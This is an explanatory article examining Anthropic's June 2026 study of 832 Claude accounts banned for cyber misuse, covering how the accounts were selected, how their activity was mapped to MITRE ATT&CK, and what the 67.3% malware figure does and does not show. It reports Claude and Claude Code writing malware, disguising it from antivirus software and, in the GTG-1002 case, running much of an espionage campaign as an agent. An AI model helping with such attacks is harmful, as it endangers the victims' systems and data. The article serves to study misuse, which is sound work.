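# Anthropic's June 2026 study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, and what its 67% figure means

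## What Anthropic reported in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a study of 832 Claude accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. Another use, found in 54 accounts (6.5%), was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Anthropic also scored how concerning each account's misuse of AI was. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The 67.3% is a share of these selected accounts, not of Claude's users or of cyberattacks in general.

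Anthropic published the study in two versions, both dated 3 June 2026. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a short summary on the company's news page. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), by Kyla Guru, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, is longer and includes the method, the scoring system and an interactive chart of the results. It appeared on the blog of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the most capable models could do if misused.

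Part of the data had come out two weeks earlier in the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), a yearly survey of security breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. Verizon released the 2026 edition on 19 May with the announcement *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Anthropic had supplied eleven months of account data for that edition and added a twelfth month for its own report.

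In both versions, Anthropic often writes "actors" where it means accounts, though one person or group may hold several accounts.

The study covers models that were publicly available at the time. Guru and colleagues contrast these with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic was still testing before any wider release. They present their findings as a record of current misuse and a guide to how attackers may use more capable models later.

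### The stages of a cyberattack

Most of Anthropic's findings concern the stage of an attack at which people turned to Claude. To illustrate the stages, suppose a thief wants the customer records of a furniture wholesaler. The thief reads the firm's website and its employees' public profiles, and picks out a bookkeeper. The thief then prepares by writing malware and renting a server from which to control it. So far nothing has touched the wholesaler's computers. Next, the thief sends the bookkeeper a phishing email, a deceptive message that tricks someone into letting an attacker in. The email looks like a supplier's invoice and has the malware attached. The bookkeeper opens the attachment and the malware runs.

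The thief now controls one computer, but the customer records are on a server elsewhere in the building. The malware sets itself to run after every restart, hides from the antivirus software and contacts the rented server for instructions. The thief gains administrator rights on the machine, searches it for stored passwords and looks up the network's other accounts and computers. The thief uses one of the passwords to log in to the server that holds the customer records. The thief gathers the records and copies them out of the company, then locks the originals and demands a ransom.

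Security specialists call the whole sequence a kill chain. Getting into the bookkeeper's computer is initial access, and everything the thief does inside the network after that is post-compromise activity. The distinction matters for the study because a thief can write malware at home over weeks and throw away the versions that fail, but inside the network the thief has to react to whatever is there, and a mistake may alert the victim. Anthropic counts account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist), lateral movement and privilege escalation (gaining wider rights on a system) among the operationally demanding techniques, which take significant time, oversight or decisions made on the spot.

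### How ATT&CK names the stages

To compare hundreds of accounts, Anthropic needed a fixed vocabulary for such steps, and it chose ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), which most of the security industry already uses. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real cases, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. MITRE's *Get Started*, a guide for new users, describes a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". Tactics correspond roughly to the stages of an attack. Version 18 of the catalogue, which Anthropic used, has 14 tactics for attacks on company networks and cloud systems, and the thief in the example used all 14.

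| Tactic in ATT&CK version 18 | What the thief does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reads the website and the staff profiles |
| Resource Development | Writes malware and rents a server |
| Initial Access | Sends the false invoice |
| Execution | Gets the bookkeeper to run the program |
| Persistence | Makes the malware survive a restart |
| Privilege Escalation | Gains an administrator's rights |
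| Defense Evasion | Hides from the antivirus software |
| Credential Access | Finds stored passwords |
| Discovery | Looks up other accounts and machines |
| Lateral Movement | Moves on to the server |
| Collection | Gathers the customer records |
| Command and Control | Sends the malware instructions from the rented server |
| Exfiltration | Copies the records out of the company |
| Impact | Locks the originals |

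In practice, attackers skip stages, go back to earlier ones or pursue several aims at once, and they hide from security software nearly all the way through.

Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim. Each technique has an ID. Phishing is T1566, under Initial Access, and Account Discovery is T1087, under Discovery. Some techniques have sub-techniques, whose IDs add a number after a point. For example, T1587 is Develop Capabilities, and T1587.001 is developing malware. The level below these is procedures, the specific ways particular attackers have carried out a technique. The false invoice for the furniture firm would be a procedure under phishing.

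Anthropic counted 560 accounts under T1587.001. MITRE places that sub-technique under Resource Development, so it describes work an attacker does to prepare for an attack. An account could be counted even if its holder never broke into anything.

MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as a common language for defenders, so a bank's security team and a government agency can both write T1566 and know that they mean the same thing. Anthropic used this vocabulary in its interactive chart, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI that Claude is. MITRE's own ATT&CK Navigator lets defenders chart how well they cover each technique. Anthropic's version shows which techniques the banned accounts used AI for, and attaches risk scores.

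The study lists 14 tactics, but the catalogue now has 15. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE released it on 28 April, after the study period but before the study was published.

### Chat, API and coding agent

The banned accounts used Claude through Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code. Claude.ai is a chat service where a person types requests and reads replies. The API, or application programming interface, lets programmers' own software send text to the model and receive its output, so the software can make thousands of requests without anyone typing them. Claude Code is a programming tool that gives the model access to a user's files and lets it run commands on the user's computer. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code.

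Claude Code is an agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions. The user sets a goal, the model picks an action, a tool performs it, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. A thief who asks a chat service for a program gets text, and then has to copy it, run it, find out why it fails and come back with the error message. A coding agent can do all of that itself, so the thief only has to look at the finished program.

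An attacker can use an agent without letting it run the attack. The thief could use Claude Code only to write the malware, then carry out every later step by hand. To take over those steps, the model needs a connection to the tools for each stage and a way to track what it has found and what to do next. Guru and colleagues call this scaffolding, meaning the code, architecture and tooling around a model that make it more capable. Claude Code comes with scaffolding for programming, and attackers can build more around it.

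Anthropic's main example is a group it labels GTG-1002 and regards as state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code to carry out much of an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Other companies have since reported attackers using agents too, including Google in *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026). *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes campaigns that automated intrusions across several platforms.

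### The three conclusions

Anthropic's summary opens with the conclusion that AI is making attackers more dangerous because they are using it in later and more complex stages of their operations. Judging by the malware figure, most of the accounts still used Claude to prepare attacks, but Anthropic reports a shift over the year from techniques for getting into a system towards work inside it. That work used to require expertise, and according to Anthropic, AI can now do it for less sophisticated attackers. The trade press focused on this point, with headlines such as Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

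In the longer report, Guru and colleagues state the same conclusion more broadly, writing that both the number of actors using AI for cyber operations and the risk of what they do are growing. The 832 accounts cannot by themselves establish growth in numbers, because the size of the group depends on how Anthropic selected it. Anthropic chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail about their activities.

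Anthropic also concludes that the usual signs of a dangerous attacker are becoming less reliable. Security teams have long judged attackers by their technical skill, the number of techniques they use and their choice of tools. When people had to do everything themselves, the ability to write malware, take over an administrator's account and find a way through an unfamiliar network was good evidence of an experienced criminal or a well-funded team. A model can now do much of this for someone who has neither the experience nor the team. Among the banned accounts, Anthropic found that skill and number of techniques were only weakly related to risk, and that it made no difference whether an account used chat, the API or Claude Code.

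Instead of these signs, Anthropic proposes looking at where in an attack someone uses AI. The accounts with the highest scores tended to use Claude for work inside a compromised network, as well as for the preparations that nearly all accounts used it for. But Anthropic expects this sign to become less useful too, because more attackers are moving towards the same techniques. The sign it expects to last is whether an attacker has built scaffolding, a system in which the model links the stages of an attack with little human input. This forecast rests heavily on GTG-1002.

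The remaining conclusion is that ATT&CK, at the time of the study, had no IDs for the autonomous behaviour that worries Anthropic most. Guru and colleagues give three examples: a model that directs a whole kill chain, a model that decides during an attack where to go next, and a model that carries out its decisions with no human intervention. Yet every action the study recorded fitted an existing ATT&CK category. Both can be true because the IDs describe only the actions, and an analyst has nowhere to note who chose them or how fast they followed one another. Suppose the furniture thief searches for passwords, moves to the server and copies the records, typing each command in person. Now suppose an agent does all this overnight while the thief sleeps. An analyst using ATT&CK would record the same techniques for both break-ins.

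Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker links techniques together. The lack of such categories is understandable. MITRE tells users not to limit themselves to the catalogue, because it covers only behaviour that someone has already observed and documented, and attacks run largely by a model were new when the study period began. Since then, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October have listed "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions in version 20.

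## Choosing 832 accounts from more than a million bans

Anthropic banned well over a million accounts during the year of the study and analysed 832 of them. To be included, an account had to attract Anthropic's attention, be banned for cyber misuse, and leave a full enough record of what its user had done. Each of these conditions affects the study's percentages.

### How an account entered the study

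Guru and colleagues found the accounts through automated safeguards and through investigations by Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team. The automated safeguards rely on classifiers, which flag requests of a given kind. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the Claude.ai chat service in Europe, describes them as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can monitor the same conversation.

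Anthropic bans only some of the users it catches. It can also warn users, limit their access or suspend them. The study covers only banned accounts, so it leaves out anyone who stopped after a warning.

The ban also had to come under the cyber parts of the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude, which changed during the year. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force when the study period began, had no general section on hacking. It prohibited breaking into computer systems under a heading about privacy and identity, and malware under one about fraud. *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a dedicated section on attacks against computers and networks, effective 15 September 2025. The current *Usage Policy* prohibits activities such as creating or distributing malware, but allows security research that the owner of a system has authorised.

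The change came about halfway through the study period. It may have made little difference to which accounts Anthropic banned, because hacking was already against the rules and the company presented the change as a clarification. But if reviewers were stricter or more consistent once they had a detailed list, Anthropic picked the later accounts by a slightly different standard from the earlier ones.

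Guru and colleagues also kept only the accounts they knew enough about to map onto ATT&CK. Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity and took the techniques from that summary. Guru and colleagues don't say how much detail was enough, or how many cyber bans they excluded for having too little.

This condition may matter because the amount of detail in an account's record depends on what the user did. Suppose the furniture thief asks Claude for malware, a classifier catches the first request, and Anthropic closes the account the same afternoon, leaving a record a few lines long. Another thief spends six weeks with Claude Code, building a program, testing it and using it on a victim. That record contains files, commands and error messages, so the second thief is much more likely to end up in the study.

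The sample therefore probably overstates how many techniques a typical account banned for cyber misuse used. It may also overstate the share that used Claude Code, since a coding agent tends to leave a fuller record than a chat. It could overstate or understate the malware figure, because a long malware project gives analysts plenty of evidence, but people who were banned after asking for malware once are likely to be missing.

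### What the 67.3% is a share of

Anthropic banned all 832 accounts for cyber misuse, including the 272 that had not used Claude to develop malware. A headline that shortens the 67.3% finding can easily imply that two-thirds of all the accounts Anthropic banned were making malware. Help Net Security avoided this mistake by giving the figure as a share of "the 832 reviewed accounts".

Anthropic's ban totals, which it publishes every six months, show that the mistake is large. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, and the January 2026 and July 2026 editions cover the next two half-years. An earlier page, *Platform Security* (2025), has the figures for the months before the study. The last column of the table is calculated from the published totals.

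| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 67.3% figure applies only to the 832 accounts in the study, not to all of Anthropic's bans. The study found 560 malware developers in a year, while 67.3% of all bans would be nearly a million in the second half of 2025 alone.

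The 832 accounts equal about 0.057% of the bans in that half-year (832 ÷ 1,450,000). Their share of all bans in the study period is between that figure and about 0.006%, which is the share if every ban from January 2025 through June 2026 is counted. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the exact share, because the study covers only part of the first half of 2025, all of the second half, and an unknown portion of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026.

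Neither percentage measures how rare cyber misuse is, because many bans have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic's help page on appeals lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy, opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service as reasons for a ban, and its page on identity checks adds use by people under 18. The Usage Policy also covers spam, election interference, sexually explicit content and much else. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents.

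Anthropic does not break its ban totals down by reason, so the number of cyber bans is unknown. The totals are also a poor guide to trends in cyber misuse. They fell by more than a third between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table. A campaign against fake accounts or a new rule on locations could cause changes that large even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

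### Who is missing

The largest gap in the sample is the people Anthropic never detected. Guru and colleagues write that the highest-risk actors "are not always the loudest or the most prolific" and often look ordinary in the techniques they use. Careful attackers are presumably harder to catch than careless ones, so the sample probably contains too few of them. But it may also contain too many serious cases, because investigators have good reason to spend their time on those, and they produce the detailed records the study needed. It is therefore hard to say whether the average account in the sample is more or less dangerous than the average misuser of Claude.

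The study also excludes people who misused another company's model. Most of the accounts misused Claude Code, and someone who wants a phishing email translated has less reason to choose it than someone who wants to write software. The share of malware developers among all people who misuse AI could well be lower than 67.3%, but the study has no data on other companies' users to test this.

The sample cannot include attackers who use open-weight models instead of Claude. Anyone can download such a model's published parameters and run it on their own machines, where no company can see the requests or close the account. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a related case from outside the study, in which a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system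 ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it. People who expect a ban or want to keep their work secret have the most reason to choose open-weight models, which is probably another reason the sample underrepresents the most cautious attackers. It may overrepresent people who needed the stronger help of a commercial model.

### Wrongful bans

Some of the 832 accounts may not have belonged to attackers. Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed in each half of 2025, and more than 10% in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all bans, and Anthropic does not publish separate figures for cyber misuse.

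Appeal figures are also a weak measure of error. In each period, users appealed only 3% to 5% of bans. Some people with a good case never appeal, and some attackers appeal hoping to get lucky. When an appeal fails, either the ban was right or the reviewer missed a mistake, and the totals don't show which. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), took the latest figures as evidence that appeals are nearly pointless, and collected complaints from developers who had received no specific reason for their bans. The complaints are anecdotal, but they are a reason not to treat a failed appeal as proof of guilt.

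The study's requirement for detail should have excluded many mistaken bans, since an account closed over one misread request has little to map. It was less likely to exclude mistaken bans of professional security testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester's account could easily meet the requirement because it could be full of well-documented attack techniques, and the client's permission, which makes the work legitimate, may not appear in the conversation. Nothing published so far indicates how often Anthropic banned testers by mistake.

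### Accounts and people

The number of accounts also differs from the number of attackers, because one organisation can be behind thousands of accounts and many strangers can share a single account. The Usage Policy forbids people to open several accounts to avoid detection or to return under a new account after a ban, but some do so anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

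These campaigns aimed to copy a model, and hackers may behave differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. One attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account behind a stolen key belongs to an innocent customer.

If Anthropic didn't merge accounts with the same owner, duplicates would hardly change the malware figure but could distort the rarer ones. For example, if one group held 20 of the 832 accounts and used all 20 for both malware and lateral movement, counting the group once would leave 813 actors. The malware share would fall from 67.3% to 66.5%, while the lateral movement share would fall by a third, from 6.5% to 4.3%.

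### The 793 cases in Verizon's report

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes an earlier version of the dataset as covering 793 "unique threat actors", which suggests that somebody had merged accounts belonging to the same actor. But Anthropic also calls its accounts actors, so the simplest reading is that both companies counted accounts, though the published descriptions don't confirm this.

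The accounts seem to have been selected the same way in both. Verizon writes that Anthropic's Safeguards Team had taken enforcement action against all 793 accounts for breaking its policy, and that each had enough behavioural data to analyse.

Verizon gives its window as March 2025 to February 2026, and Anthropic gives its own as March 2025 to March 2026. Counted as whole calendar months, these would be twelve and thirteen months, but Guru and colleagues count them as eleven and twelve. The dates and the counts agree if the data began and ended partway through a month.

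The additional month added 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month over the first eleven. This does not necessarily mean misuse fell, because investigators may not have finished documenting the latest cases, or Anthropic may have revised the earlier selection before publishing its own version. Either way, the two datasets overlap almost entirely, so a number that appears in both has not been independently confirmed.

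### Generalising from the 832

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains that ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, but that this does not mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit. The figure covers only breaches that succeeded, that someone noticed and that reached Verizon in enough detail. Likewise, the 67.3% is the share that developed malware among accounts that someone used for cyber misuse, that Anthropic detected and banned, and whose activity it could describe well enough to classify.

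A larger sample would not remove these conditions. If Anthropic had drawn 832 accounts at random from all its cyber bans, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. That margin covers only the chance variation in random sampling, and Anthropic did not choose these accounts at random.

The possible error in the 67% figure depends on how many cyber bans the study left out. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 5,000 in all. The true share would be 11% if none of the 4,168 accounts outside the study had developed malware, and 95% if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but the published data are not enough to narrow the range. A count of all cyber bans, with even a rough note of the reason for each, would help more than another thousand detailed cases.

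The study is more reliable as a profile of the misuse that Anthropic detected and documented well. It serves that purpose better than the company's case reports, which Anthropic says "aren't typical misuse" because it picks the most notable and novel operations. The 832 accounts include many unremarkable ones, and they show the range of things people tried to do with Claude and which of these often occurred together.

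The sample cannot show how common cyber misuse is among Claude's users, because it contains no ordinary users. It also cannot show how many attackers use AI, because every account in it used AI by definition. To find that out, researchers would have to examine a broad set of attacks, including those carried out without AI, for signs that a model was involved.

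## Sorting the accounts' activity by attack technique

Anthropic picked out the attacker behaviours in each account summary and matched each one to a technique in version 18 of ATT&CK. Each match is one observation, and the study has 13,873 of them. Guru and colleagues describe this process only briefly.

Guru and colleagues say version 18 of ATT&CK was live at the time. But MITRE did not release it until October 2025, according to *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (Kovacs, 2025). That was about seven months into the study period, so Anthropic must have labelled the earliest cases some time after they happened, or relabelled them. This at least means that all 832 accounts are labelled with the same vocabulary.

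### A worked example

Suppose the furniture thief uses Claude for three days. On the first day, Claude Code writes a program that searches a computer's folders for spreadsheets and automatically sends copies to a rented server. On the second day, the thief complains that antivirus software keeps deleting the program, and Claude rewrites it so that the software is less likely to recognise it. On the third day, the thief asks for an email that looks like a supplier's invoice, and Anthropic closes the account.

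The summary might read: "User built a program that finds spreadsheets and uploads them automatically, reworked it to avoid antivirus software, and drafted a fake invoice." An analyst could match it to ATT&CK like this:

| Behaviour in the summary | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Built a malicious program | Malware development (T1587.001) | Resource Development |
| Program finds spreadsheets | Data from Local System (T1005) | Collection |
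| Program uploads them automatically | Automated Exfiltration (T1020) | Exfiltration |
| Reworked it to avoid antivirus software | Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Defense Evasion |
| Drafted a fake invoice | Phishing (T1566) | Initial Access |

The account adds five observations to the total, each under a different tactic. Together they look like an attack that ran from preparation to theft, although the bookkeeper has not received the email.

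Four of the five labels come from a single program. A stricter analyst might treat finding and uploading the spreadsheets as features of the malware and record three techniques instead of five. Guru and colleagues do not publish a rule for such cases.

### Accounts, observations and techniques

The study reports its results in three units, and confusing them can change a figure about tenfold. For example, 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, but it makes up only 0.7% of the observations, or roughly 97 of the 13,873. The share of accounts measures how many attackers sought this kind of help, while the share of observations measures how much of the recorded activity it made up. The share of observations is bound to be small for any one technique because a typical account used many. Even a technique that every account used would make up only 6% of the observations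 if it were counted once per account (832 ÷ 13,873).

The remaining unit is the number of distinct techniques, 482. Each technique counts once, whether one account used it or, as with malware development, 560 did, so the total shows the range of the activity but not how common any of it was. Guru and colleagues call these "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) counts only 211 top-level techniques in the enterprise part of version 17.1, so the 482 must include sub-techniques. A few of the 482 come from MITRE's separate catalogue for mobile phones, which supplied about 1% of the observations.

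Dividing the observations by the accounts gives a mean of 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. These are different measures, but they are close enough to suggest that Anthropic recorded each technique once per account. If it had counted every request or command, an attacker who spent weeks on one program could have hundreds of observations, and the mean would probably be far above 16. Guru and colleagues also call the observations "actions", a word that Help Net Security repeated, but someone who wrote phishing emails every day for a month probably counts the same as someone who wrote one.

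Using sixteen techniques may also have taken less work than it sounds, because one program can account for many labels. If the thief's program also survived restarts, looked up user accounts and took instructions from a server, it would get several more. Guru and colleagues write that such breadth might have been a sign of a well-resourced, mature operation five years ago. But the study has no count of earlier attackers' techniques made in the same way, so it can't compare those attackers with today's accounts.

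The same effect could help explain why the least skilled accounts in Anthropic's summary used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled, since ordinary malware has many functions no matter who asks for it. In the earlier version of the data, Verizon found accounts with 40 or 50 techniques. It describes these as campaigns over many sessions, in which attackers treated Claude as a co-developer.

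### What the accounts used Claude for

The table shows the main results by share of accounts. Guru and colleagues give some results only as percentages, so the counts marked "about" are calculated from those percentages.

| Technique or tactic | What it means | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Building one's own tools for attacks | 574 | 69% |
| Malware development (T1587.001), part of the above | Writing malicious software | 560 | 67.3% |
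| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Disguising code so that security software does not recognise it | about 538 | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | Searching a computer for files worth taking | about 465 | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | Disabling, bypassing or tampering with security tools | about 457 | about 55% |
| Process Injection (T1055) | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program | about 252 | 30.3% |
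| Any Defense Evasion technique | Avoiding detection in any way | about 702 | 84.4% |
| Any Lateral Movement technique | Moving to other machines in the network | 54 | 6.5% |

Most accounts appear in several rows. At least 266 accounts used Claude both to write malware and to disguise code, because the two groups add up to 266 more than the 832 accounts studied. The real overlap is probably much larger, since people who write malware have good reason to hide it from antivirus software.

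Guru and colleagues' examples of capability development include software that many people would not call malware. They mention code that runs inside other programs, but also automated account management and ways to defeat canvas fingerprinting, which websites use to recognise a visitor's browser. The latter tools would suit someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts, and they need not damage or take over anybody's computer. If Anthropic counted many of them as malware development, the 67.3% covers a wider range of software than "malware" suggests. The study does not divide the 560 accounts by type of program.

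The accounts used 32 of the 64 techniques that MITRE lists under Defense Evasion in its enterprise and mobile catalogues. Tactics from later in an attack were much less common. Impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data) and exfiltration each made up 2.8% of the observations, privilege escalation 2.4% and lateral movement 0.7%, together 8.7% or about 1,200 observations. Guru and colleagues report that 22.5% of accounts used Claude for "privilege escalation and impact stages", but they don't make clear whether this is the share for each stage or for the two combined.

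Verizon's analysis of the earlier 793 accounts has the most detailed figures on initial access, or how attackers get into a system. It counted 837 observations of AI-assisted initial access, of which 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Some techniques common in real attacks were rare among the accounts. These included attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and permissions across a company's network, and the theft or forgery of Kerberos tickets, the digital passes that let a user log in to multiple services without retyping a password. Guru and colleagues also found relatively little manipulation of cloud infrastructure and few attempts at container escape, which means breaking out of the isolated environment in which a program runs. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services, the ordinary tools for logging in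 to another machine remotely.

These techniques are far more prominent in reports of actual break-ins. Ryan and colleagues labelled sentences from 83 intrusion reports published between 2020 and 2025. Remote services alone made up 9.2% of their labels, about 13 times the share for all lateral movement in Anthropic's data. Stealing passwords from an operating system made up another 4.1%, and phishing only 2.7%.

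The comparison is rough because Ryan and colleagues counted a technique again each time a new sentence described it. More importantly, incident investigators and Anthropic see different parts of an attack. After a break-in, investigators reconstruct what happened inside the victim's network, where the attacker's weeks of programming left little trace. Anthropic sees the programming but misses whatever the attacker later does without Claude. Someone who writes malware with Claude and then moves through the network with a free hacking tool would appear in Anthropic's data as a malware developer and in an investigator's report as an intruder. The scarcity of Kerberos attacks among the accounts therefore doesn't show that these attackers avoided them. They may already have had good tools for the job, or may never have got that far.

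### Writing code and carrying out an attack

Verizon says Anthropic's labels cover both accounts that had Claude write code for a technique and accounts that used Claude as an agent to carry it out. The labels may also include people who only asked questions, since Verizon also describes the techniques as ones that attackers "researched". Neither company has published how many observations involve each kind of use.

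Labelling code by what it can do is standard industry practice. MITRE's entries for malicious programs list the techniques each program has used or can use. This helps a defender who has found the program on a company's computers and needs to know what it might do next. The method is less suited to an account study, because readers are likely to take "used AI for lateral movement" to mean that somebody moved through a network.

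A large share of the accounts misused Claude Code, but they did not necessarily use it to attack anyone, since someone can have the agent test new malware on a spare laptop.

Even when Claude carried out a technique against a real target, the label does not show whether it worked. If an agent tries a stolen password on a server and the server rejects it, an analyst can still record the attempt. The 54 lateral movement accounts may belong to people who moved through a victim's network, people who tried and failed, and people who wrote a tool to do it but never used it. The study does not count victims or successful break-ins among the 832 accounts.

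This uncertainty matters for more than half of the accounts, which got the label Data from Local System for code to steal data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works with MITRE on ATT&CK, defines this technique as searching a computer's files, databases or memory for sensitive material before taking it away. In an actual attack, this happens after the attacker has got into the computer, but someone who only writes a program to do it gets the same label.

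Published readings of this result contradict each other. Guru and colleagues write that attackers wanted help to harvest data from compromised systems. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, describe the same 55.9% as pulling data from "the attacker's own systems". They work for Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting intruders inside networks, and they class the technique as one that would not show up on a victim's network. Their wording doesn't fit the definition, since attackers have no need to steal from their own computers. But if most of these accounts were building and testing data-stealing programs, they may be right about where much of the work took place. If Guru and colleagues' wording is literally true, about 465 accounts had got inside somebody's system. It isn't possible to tell from the published data which reading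 is closer.

### How much of the use was preparation

Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to build things such as malicious code while preparing an attack, and use it far less to make decisions inside a live network. The malware figure supports the first claim, and the low figures for lateral movement and remote services support the second. They support it even if the labels were applied too broadly, because if some of the 54 accounts only wrote code, even fewer used Claude to move through a network.

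The other common techniques are harder to describe as preparation. Of the four most common, MITRE places only capability development before the attack. It lists disguising code and disabling security tools under Defense Evasion, and searching for files under Collection. Going by the stages in ATT&CK, more than half of the accounts sought help with something that happens on a victim's computer. This counts as preparation only if Claude mostly wrote the code before the attacks. That is plausible, and Anthropic's investigators have seen the records, but it can't be inferred from the labels alone.

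The 8.7% figure also covers only four late tactics, leaving out others that largely take place after a break-in, including Discovery, Collection and Credential Access. MITRE divides some tactics more finely than others. It lists far more ways of evading detection than of moving between machines, so one elaborate program can receive several evasion labels, while a week of moving around a network may receive one or two. The share of accounts is less sensitive to this and gives a fairer comparison. It still shows a very large gap, with 84.4% for evasion and 6.5% for lateral movement.

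Attackers sometimes develop malware after an attack has begun. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) classes malware development as work done outside the victim's systems and mostly invisible to the target, but its examples include a set of destructive attacks in Poland in 2025. When the victims' security software detected the malware, the attackers modified it and tried again the same day. If they had used Claude to modify it, that use would have been labelled malware development, even though the attack was already under way.

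MITRE's definition also includes tools for use after a break-in. Writing a program that spreads from machine to machine counts as preparation, even though the program's purpose is lateral movement. If Claude writes such a program well, it has helped with the difficult late stage of the attack without connecting to the victim's network. Guru and colleagues are probably right that most of the accounts used Claude before an attack or away from the target, but Claude's help may still have mattered in the later stages. Anthropic could separate when and where the accounts used Claude from which stage it helped with by marking each observation as advice, code, or an action against a real target.

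### Errors in the mapping

A behaviour that Anthropic's summary leaves out will not get a label. Brief episodes are presumably the most likely to be left out. If an attacker spends five weeks programming and one afternoon trying to reach a second machine, a short summary may mention only the programming. A summary can also lead to labels that the record does not support. An analyst who reads "data-stealing malware" may add labels for everything such programs usually do, whether or not this one did it.

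Some labels are also easy to confuse. Suppose the furniture thief downloads somebody else's malware and has Claude add a feature. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) covers malware that attackers download, buy, or steal and repurpose. But MITRE's examples of malware development include the group APT-C-36, which added new capabilities to existing malware. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether to count the thief among the 560 malware developers, and both could cite MITRE's pages in support.

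Sub-techniques are especially prone to this. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) notes that they describe finer variations of a behaviour, so an analyst needs more specific evidence to tell them apart. Malware development is a sub-technique, but its parent technique has only 14 more accounts, so mix-ups between malware and the other things an attacker might build could hardly change the result.

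Trained people disagree about ATT&CK labels fairly often. Ryan and colleagues had two researchers label the sentences from their intrusion reports and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. The average was 0.68, even after the researchers reviewed 981 sentences where agreement was low. Agreement stayed below the quality threshold of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques, even with sub-techniques left out. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports a similar weighted kappa of 0.67 for two researchers who judged whether existing labels were correct.

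Anthropic may have used a model for some or all of this work. Guru and colleagues do not say who or what did the mapping, though they do report that Claude graded each account's technical skill for the risk score. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three AI models on the related task of finding techniques in automated records of what suspicious programs did when run in isolation. It reports an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of right labels that the models found. The models missed techniques that the records plainly showed and asserted others without evidence. All three missed all 21 cases of masquerading, which means making a malicious file look legitimate.

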